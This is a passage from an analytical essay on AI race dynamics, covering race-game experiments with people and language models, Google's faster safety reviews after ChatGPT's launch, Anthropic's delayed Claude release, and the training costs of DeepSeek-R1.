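At a 10% risk, Unsafe gives the better result whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix their choices. A player who chose Unsafe once in a nine-round race and Safe in every other round would finish half a step ahead of a rival who always chose Safe, with only a 10% risk even in the most dangerous version.

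### What predicted an unsafe choice

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 338 participants and their 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum risk was 90% and 55.8% when it was 60%, though the researchers had expected safer play at the higher risk. Before the race, they also measured each participant's taste for risk by offering a choice of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often the participant chose Unsafe.

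The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. In this group the Unsafe share was 64.0%. The difference from the other two groups is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in the regressions. The groups also played at different times and had different mixes of participants, with 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. The drop from 64% to 56% may be a response to danger, but the evidence is weak.

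The clearest pattern came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not registered beforehand. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression the coefficient is 0.607, and since the regression measures changes in the logarithm of the odds, the odds ratio is

exp(0.607) ≈ 1.83.

A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival chose Unsafe. This figure applies to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were about level with their rival.

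The true effect could be smaller. A rival's last move is partly a reply to the player's own earlier moves, so the regression does not isolate cause and effect. The type of model that the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, yields a coefficient of only 0.282 (an odds ratio of about 1.33), which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). That model may underestimate the effect, because a pair who provoked each other early on would get a high baseline.

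The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). This result is no longer significant when the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were no more cautious than those who were behind. The experiment therefore only mildly challenges models in which laggards give up.

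### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models played the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, with 60 players per model. Most are small, inexpensive models rather than their developers' best, though Claude Opus 5 is an exception.

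| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 | What best predicted the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last choice |
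| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but for no discernible reason, while people tended to follow their rivals. People also differed far more from one another. A clustering program sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two patterns, both of which began with both players choosing Safe.

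Several models chose Unsafe much less often when the maximum risk was higher. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Over the same range, Gemini-3-Flash's Unsafe share fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. Instructions could have an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues used six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from cautious to bold about taking risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

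It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not give the full test to the seven models in the comparison. Some of the models' choices may therefore be reactions to the wording of the prompt rather than to the incentives.

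The same study has some rare experimental data on adding competitors, one way that news about costs could affect a race. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals.

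### Does news of danger slow people down?

The results from human participants do not fit well with the prediction that a greater perceived hazard supports pacing. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect, while participants often responded to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. If AI developers behave like these participants, a frightening demonstration by a rival would lead them to ask whether the rival was cutting corners, and then to cut corners too.

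The best reply is that a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risks. In the formal models, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so each firm also has a reason to want the other to slow down. Players who lost the race in the game could not suffer a setback at all.

Participants also received new information about their rival in every round but none about the danger, because they learned the maximum risk at the start and it never changed. They might have reacted differently if they had learned halfway through that the risk was 90% rather than 60%.

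People's choices hardly changed between 60% and 90%. One could also argue that the two levels are not different enough, since for players who stick to one choice, racing together and being careful together are both stable at either level, much as they are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. This argument is weaker when players can copy each other's last move. A simulation with such players, which Pham and colleagues reconstructed from the human study, predicts 98% Unsafe choices at 60% and only 2% at 90%.

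When the danger is shared, people do seem to respond to it. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) compared the same two probabilities in a game without rivals. Over 28 days, 286 people played one round a day in groups of six that changed daily. Everyone started each round with 100 points and could give some up. If the group gave at least 300 points, its members kept the rest. Otherwise, there was a 60% or 90% chance that they would all lose what they had left. Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% at the higher one.

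This result came from a small change in individual behavior. Average contributions rose from 48 points to 52, and the target required an average of 50, so a few extra points were enough for many groups to reach it. Because the risk changed halfway through, the experiment resembles the arrival of news more closely than one with a fixed risk would. Szekely and colleagues found that the norms people developed under high risk eroded less easily when the risk changed.

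Shared danger does not guarantee restraint, however. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an earlier version of the game in which only about half of the groups reached their target, even when the chance of losing everything was 90%. Neither version offered a prize for contributing less than the others. An AI developer faces both the shared danger and such a prize, which could easily cancel a response as small as four points in a hundred.

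### Experiments that vary the news

No known experiment gives people capability, adoption and cost news separately and then measures their restraint. The nearest is a trial with German companies. According to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), Menkhoff told one randomly chosen group about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and told another how many firms in their industry used AI. These are roughly capability news and adoption news. Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* reports that both made managers more optimistic about AI's potential. Both also made firms more likely to be using AI a year later if the respondent had a lot of authority. News of competitors' adoption had separate effects. Firms already using AI cut their prices, and those not yet using it became more optimistic about their business.

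Other trials tested adoption news alone. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries and told half of them what share of similar firms had invested in AI. Most had underestimated this share. The informed firms planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the others. They responded to news about domestic competitors, but not measurably to news about foreign ones. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar trial with about 3,000 Italian firms and found that the news raised plans to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI.

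Adoption news can evidently make firms hurry to adopt a technology themselves. But these firms buy and use AI, and none of them had to decide whether to shorten a safety test, so their hurry didn't involve the kind of risk that matters here.

Research on attitudes to an AI race has varied the arguments participants read more than the facts. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey in which respondents read randomly assigned articles about competition between the United States and China. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead, and another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophe. Such a survey can show which argument persuades people, but not how they would react to an unexpected user count or price.

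### A direct test

A better experiment could keep the race between two companies but make them share the danger, so that one company's recklessness could wipe out both players' earnings. Before starting, participants would see a forecast of the rival's capability, users and costs, so that they all began with the same expectations. After the fourth round, each would receive one of five randomly assigned reports.

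| Group | Report after round four |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Everything matches the forecast |
| Capability | The rival's system can do much more than forecast |
| Adoption | The rival has many more users than forecast |
| Cost | The rival has reached the forecast capability for much less money |
| Danger | The technology is more likely to cause a disaster than forecast |

The surprises would have to be about equally large, although test points, users and dollars have no common unit. The experimenters could first ask a separate group of people for predictions, then set each figure at a level that the group gave a 5% chance of exceeding. The reports should also use similar wording and describe the same rival, because a careless phrase in one report could easily produce a difference that looked like an effect of the news. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) tested the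 effect of a competitor's description separately from the way the competitor played, in an online auction where losers also paid their bids. It found that people escalated more when the competitor was labelled human than when it was labelled an optimising machine.

The experimenters could separate the effect of the news from the effect of the rival's conduct by having every participant play against an earlier player's recorded moves, and telling them so. The rival would then behave identically in all five groups. Assigning the recordings at random would also let the experimenters test whether a rival's Unsafe moves cause participants to make more Unsafe moves.

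Participants might speed up because the news changed what they could earn, or because any striking news about a rival alarmed them. Two versions of the experiment would help to distinguish these causes. In one, the news would not affect payoffs. In the other, adoption news would increase the prize for leading and cost news would let both companies move faster, as in the formal models. The capability group would need a further split, because Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that competitors become less careful when they learn they are close and more careful when they learn they are far apart. Another group could learn that a new company had entered, which would separate the effect of lower costs from the effect of more competitors.

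The main outcome would be how often participants chose Safe after the report. They could also promise beforehand to pay for a safety review, and the experimenters could record how many kept the promise. Actions are a better measure than statements here because participants may say they value safety but not act on it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. The game's developers found that players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

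Such an experiment would have to be large. In the study by Fernández Domingos and Han, the share of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 0.24 across participants. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 565 people in each of its five groups, or some 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points between two groups. That is affordable with online volunteers playing for a few pounds. The people who set release dates at AI companies would be more informative participants, but there are few of them. If they varied as much as the volunteers, an experiment with 25 in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

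## ChatGPT: record use of a familiar model

No experiment has yet compared the effect of news about a rival's users with the effect of news about what its system can do, but the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was close to a natural experiment. OpenAI's main competitors already had models of roughly the same ability, so over the following weeks they mainly learned how many people wanted one. Within about two months, Google had loosened its review of AI products.

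### A small change to an old model

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, an update of the 2020 language model GPT-3, with further training for conversation. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people behind it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said that it came from the same language model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022, and that the company hadn't wanted to oversell it as a big advance. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that the models' raw abilities did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users want, said that outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year.

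The further training used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared responses to a prompt, and OpenAI trained the model to give the kind they preferred. InstructGPT had gone through much the same process. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversational data and encouraged behavior useful in an assistant, such as asking a question when a request is unclear. Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a big positive effect.

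Competitors were even less impressed. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary". LeCun had reason to play down a rival's success, but Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, also said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that the underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

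One could object that ease of use is itself a capability. For someone who can't work out how to prompt GPT-3, a model that understands an ordinary request can do something new. Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted, and that they could get it through further exchanges with the model. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, described GPT-3's interface as usable but clunky, whereas ChatGPT kept track of what the user had already said. An early review, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, found ChatGPT's writing more detailed and coherent than that of earlier models. In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, Kelsey Piper and a co-author attribute the field's fast progress mainly to larger training runs but partly to "schlep", the tedious work of turning a model into something people can use.

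The failure of Meta's BlenderBot gives this objection some support. It came out three months before ChatGPT, and the public was not interested. A chat window was therefore not enough to attract users, and people must have liked something about ChatGPT's answers. LeCun thought BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it too safe, for example by having it change the subject when a user mentioned religion. According to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023), OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom on such topics. If LeCun was right, part of ChatGPT's advantage came from looser limits, which a competitor could copy by relaxing its own.

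Google's experience also suggests that the tuning was harder than it looked. Google had months to respond and strong reasons to hurry, yet many of its employees thought the chatbot it produced was bad. So ChatGPT was partly a capability surprise, even for Google, because it showed that a modest amount of extra training could improve an existing model more than OpenAI's competitors had assumed. Competitors did not learn that OpenAI had a much more powerful model, because ChatGPT didn't use one.

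For most of the public, by contrast, ChatGPT was a capability surprise, even though the technology was already months old. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who work with the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. Because of the overhang, new users saw several years of progress in one evening.

### How many users OpenAI expected

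OpenAI's expectations are unusually well documented because its employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would attract. According to a report in The Atlantic, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, the highest guess in a betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on the company's internal chat, in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic. The two accounts, published almost a year and about two years after the launch, disagree about the top guess, perhaps because they describe different polls. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, so most guesses in The Verge's account were too low by a factor of at least 20.

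OpenAI had only limited evidence of demand from a trial. It had given the chatbot to about 50 friends and relatives of the team, and Fedus recalled that around 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two of them were company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, which later looked promising but could hardly have supported a forecast of millions of users. The computing capacity OpenAI set aside also shows how little demand it expected. Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep.

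Later figures vary widely. The best known comes from the bank UBS, which used traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, as Cyprus Mail (2023) reported. Roose reported a much lower figure in The New York Times the same week, citing two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own numbers.

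| Period | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million users | OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2 million users | Tweet by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| January 2023 | 100 million monthly users, 13 million visitors a day | UBS, using Similarweb data |
| Early February 2023 | More than 30 million users, 5 million visits a day | Two people who spoke to Roose |
| December 2024 | 300 million weekly users | The Verge |

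Definitions alone don't explain the gap between 30 million and 100 million. ChatGPT can't have had 13 million visitors a day but only 5 million visits, since every visitor makes at least one visit, unless its traffic collapsed at the end of January. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* reported a UBS figure of 123 million monthly visitors, 116% more than the month before, which implies about 57 million in December. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a note on Roose's column, considered 30 million much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. An insider's count does seem better than such an estimate, though Roose's sources were anonymous and he doesn't say what counted as a user.

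Even the lower figure is an enormous adoption surprise, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million users. But ChatGPT's record of 100 million users in two months depends on the UBS estimate. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. If sign-ups count as users, Meta's social network Threads broke the record in July 2023, when it passed 100 million within five days of its launch. Threads had an advantage that ChatGPT lacked, because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts.

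Google first changed course in December 2022, when the public count of ChatGPT users was only one or two million. UBS didn't publish the 100 million figure until the start of February 2023, so Google couldn't have been reacting to it. Google must have been alarmed by how fast use was growing and by what people were using ChatGPT for, which included questions they might otherwise have typed into a search engine.

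OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood that publicizing a user count could cause trouble. When Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet and said that advertising such rapid growth was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange. Other people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations of the next model. Neither concern is quite the same as a fear of provoking Google, so the episode doesn't show that Altman was trying to prevent a race.

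### How Google changed course

Google employees had chatted with the company's own chatbot, LaMDA, during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. About a week after ChatGPT came out, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose from mistakes, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) carried. Dean said the models still made things up and were not ready for a broad rollout. ChatGPT had a million users by then, so the first news of its adoption did not change what Google's leaders told their staff.

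ChatGPT may already have been changing Google's plans. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December that Google's management had declared a "code red", and according to Business Insider, Pichai told numerous groups to refocus on the threat to search. According to a longer New York Times article in January, which Khaleej Times reprinted, a panel of senior executives had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review Google's AI plans. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned for several meetings, and the company now intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot.

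The same article describes three changes to the safety process. Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. It planned to let teams that develop AI conduct some reviews themselves. It would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products the company would try to reduce toxic or false output rather than prevent it.

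Google's new chatbot, Bard, tested the revised process. In February an employee posted an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, Endicott's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that almost 7,000 people saw the message. A tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In March, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, reportedly overruled her team's risk assessment, and Bard launched soon afterward. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders had decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

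The evidence for these events is uneven.

| Reported change or event at Google | What reporters relied on |
|---|---|
| Teams switch to AI products under the code red | An internal memo and an audio recording |
| Faster reviews, self-review and a new risk level | A slide presentation |
| Employees describe Bard as dangerous | Screenshots of an internal discussion |
| Two reviewers try to stop Bard, and Gennai overrules an assessment | News investigations that drew on staff accounts and internal documents |
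| Ethics staff hear that they should not get in the way of new AI tools | Staff accounts |
| Dean tells researchers to hold back papers | Two people with knowledge of the meeting |

The documents show that Google intended to accept more risk, whatever its spokespeople say, because a slide about risk used the word "recalibrate". But the slides were a plan, and they don't show how many days Google cut from a typical review or which tests it dropped. The Bard decision is better evidence of actual harm to the review process, because Google went against a particular assessment. However, the public record of that decision depends heavily on what employees told reporters.

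Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of the Bloomberg investigation, draws on 18 current and former workers, and Digital Trends repeats their description of the ethics team as "disempowered and demoralized". These accounts deserve some caution, because Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in January and people who had lost a job or an argument may have given reporters a one-sided picture. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023) reports that one employee considered the rules for Bard "reasonably clear and relatively robust", and that a Google spokesperson said the review process set up in 2018 still applied to AI products. These statements are compatible with the critics' account, since Google could have kept the process but lowered the standard for passing it. Gennai reportedly said that a fairness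 score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a product, though child safety still required 100%.

Restricting publication may have been the most lasting change. Dean told researchers in February that they could share their work only after Google had turned it into products, because OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. A surprise about a rival's users had made it harder for everyone to see what Google's laboratories were doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is a longer monitoring lag, which is one of the conditions under which pacing breaks down.

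### What the user numbers taught competitors

In that model, adoption news leads to racing if it convinces a company that being ahead will bring in more money. ChatGPT used an old AI model, so a strictly logical competitor might have concluded that a good interface matters more than a more capable model. It would then have hurried to release what it already had, with no reason to speed up research. Google's first steps fit this description fairly well, since the Green Lane and the list of 20 products were about launches. However, the race to release products had become a race to develop better models by April 2023, when Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to "accelerate our progress in AI", as Pichai put it.

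One reason may be that users help improve a model. Riedl thought OpenAI had gained a real advantage by releasing its models, because it could use people's reactions to bad answers in further training. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI, said engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied such feedback. If early users make a model better and a better model attracts more users, a company that is a few months late could stay behind.

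Sam Schillace, an executive at Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, made this fear explicit in an email to colleagues in March 2023. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces part of a New York Times report about the email. Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product would be the long-term winner, and that the difference was sometimes "measured in weeks". The email establishes that a senior executive made this argument, but one email can't show how many of his colleagues accepted it.

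User numbers can also affect a company's reputation in a way that the formal models leave out. Google had feared that the public would blame it for a chatbot's mistakes, but millions of people used ChatGPT despite its many mistakes. Semafor's *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* reported in 2026 that Fox, a Google executive, thought the company's brand had required it to let a competitor go first and get people used to less reliable information. If so, Google might have relaxed its standards even without fearing it would fall behind, because ChatGPT's popularity had shown that the public tolerated errors more than Google had believed.

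That explanation makes it unclear how much of Google's earlier caution was about safety. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, said that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong business reason to risk its reputation. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder who had left to start a competitor, said that Google's leaders had been unwilling to undermine their existing revenue. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Both critics may have been biased against Google, but their argument is plausible, so we shouldn't count the whole delay to Google's chatbot as restraint. The purpose of Google's review process, however, was to find and reduce harm, so speeding it up because of ChatGPT is racing by any reasonable definition.

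### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but chose not to release Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses this decision as an example. The paper explains how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions through costly signals, which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it fails to follow through. Any company can say it cares about safety, but one that doesn't is unlikely to give up money to look as if it does.

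*Decoding Intentions* distinguishes four ways a company can signal its intentions. It can tie its hands with a public commitment, sink costs at the start, pay in installments over time, or pay up front for something that may later earn the money back. The paper classifies Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because while it waited Anthropic passed up publicity, customers and probably investment that it could not recover later. The paper contrasts this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Helen Toner, one of the paper's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison reportedly annoyed Altman.

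The delay was a real sacrifice, but it is a doubtful example of a signal. Few people outside Anthropic knew in 2022 how good Claude was, so its absence could hardly have reassured competitors. Anthropic had also made no public promise to wait, and would have lost little by changing its mind. Its losses came from waiting, which is almost the reverse of the paper's general definition, under which a sender loses by backing down. By the time the decision was widely known, it could still improve Anthropic's reputation, but it was too late to calm the competition.

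Anthropic also kept to its earlier position when it released Claude in March 2023, since it had been waiting for another company to launch first and OpenAI had done so. This form of restraint lasts only until the least patient competitor launches. OpenAI's launch would have met Anthropic's condition even if only 50,000 people had signed up, so the size of the adoption surprise matters much less in Anthropic's case than in Google's.

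### Other reasons for the hurry

OpenAI was already racing before it had any surprising user numbers. In mid-November 2022, its executives told employees to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives feared that competitors would upstage the company with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, according to people who spoke to Roose. Members of the team gave The Verge a more flattering explanation, saying that Schulman and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The two motives could both have been present. Roose doesn't name the feared competitors, but some observers have speculated that OpenAI's staff had heard how good Claude was. If so, rumors about an unreleased model's capability caused some of the hurry that Anthropic hoped to avoid.

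It is less clear that the deadline damaged OpenAI's safety work. Most of the system already existed, and testers had been using earlier versions for a few months. But nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, so the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks trying to make the chatbot produce unwanted outputs. External groups did the same. Agarwal told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs they found, and that the risk seemed acceptable for a research preview. The Atlantic reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. OpenAI expected few users, so it applied the standard it had used for a tool for software developers to a product that tens of millions of people were about to use.

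OpenAI had spent months testing and refining GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, and planned to release it in early 2023. ChatGPT's popularity therefore can't explain why OpenAI developed GPT-4, and GPT-4's arrival in March 2023 is not evidence that the adoption surprise sped up research. Microsoft had also been planning a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Its ethicists and other employees raised concerns about the plan around May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using a model that OpenAI described as more advanced than ChatGPT's. Microsoft may have launched it sooner because of ChatGPT.

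Google also reacted because ChatGPT looked like a substitute for search, a business worth $149 billion, at a time when its search revenue was growing by only 4% a year. Most adoption surprises would not pose this kind of threat. An equally popular AI product for making pictures or music would probably not have brought back the founders. The threat was still mostly hypothetical, since Google held at least 90% of the search market and an analyst at Morgan Stanley remained confident in its position. OpenAI reacted similarly when its own main product came under pressure. Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

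Meta is a rough comparison because it received the same news about ChatGPT's users but had no search engine to protect. Its employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster, according to one person's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer. These reports describe nothing at Meta like the Green Lane or the decision on Bard. Reporters may have looked less closely at Meta, and two companies are a very small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if user numbers mainly weaken restraint at companies that could lose those users.

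## DeepSeek-R1: low cost and open weights

Unlike ChatGPT, which alarmed companies that had users to lose, DeepSeek-R1 alarmed people who had bet on AI staying expensive. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the model and its weights on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and word spread that it had cost less than $6 million to train. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, and that night Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. The cost figure had already been public for a month, so R1 is a useful case for working out what kind of news people were reacting to.

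### How R1 compared with o1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It takes o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Recent coding problems (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
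| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Ten benchmarks have scores for both R1 and o1, and each model leads on five. R1's leads are small, but o1 leads by 17 points on short factual questions and by 8 points on editing code. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

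R1's capability was news mainly because it showed that another company could build a reasoning model so soon. Until then, OpenAI's o1 had been the only one on the market. R1 did not put DeepSeek ahead, because OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, which Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considered far more powerful.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek made R1 by giving further training to DeepSeek-V3, a general model that it had released in December 2024. The famous cost figure is V3's. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the training at 2.788 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for one hour). The chips were Nvidia H800s, which exchange data more slowly than the H100s that US rules kept out of China. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent:

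2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000.

Nearly all of this time, 2.664 million hours, went on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. DeepSeek gave the figure for R1 only in a later version of the R1 paper, which Nature also published, so it can't have influenced investors in January.

DeepSeek warned in the V3 report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the purchase of the chips and salaries, and the report has 139 technical authors. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, thought that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek reportedly had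 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half of what a major US laboratory had.

However, $5.6 million is a believable price for one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model like V3 takes about 2.5 million GPU hours. Thompson's figures in Stratechery also make the price plausible, since the run would have taken about 0.7 million GPU hours at the chips' theoretical top speed, and DeepSeek only had to keep them working at a quarter of that speed. Many people mistakenly compared the price of this single run with the whole budgets of American companies.

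### How DeepSeek lowered the cost

The largest saving came from an existing design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many small parts, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for each token. This design leaves some chips idle if the model keeps sending tokens to the same few experts. DeepSeek therefore added an adjustable bonus to the score used to select each expert, and lowered the bonus when that expert was overloaded.

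DeepSeek also saved memory. A language model keeps a record of every earlier token in a conversation, which can take up much of a chip's memory, so V3 stores a compressed version. DeepSeek did many of the training calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

DeepSeek's engineers also found ways to make up for the H800's slow connections. They arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while calculating, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. Thompson argued that this much effort made sense only for a company that couldn't get better chips. American laboratories had found it easier to buy more chips from Nvidia.

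For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program checked them. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the other 15:

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Comparing the answers with each other removes the need for a second large model, which a common older method uses to estimate how well an answer is going. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

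### Why the market fell a month late

If the low cost of training had been enough to frighten investors, Nvidia's shares should have fallen around the New Year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3's weights, then the report with the cost figure |
| 11 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its phone app |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
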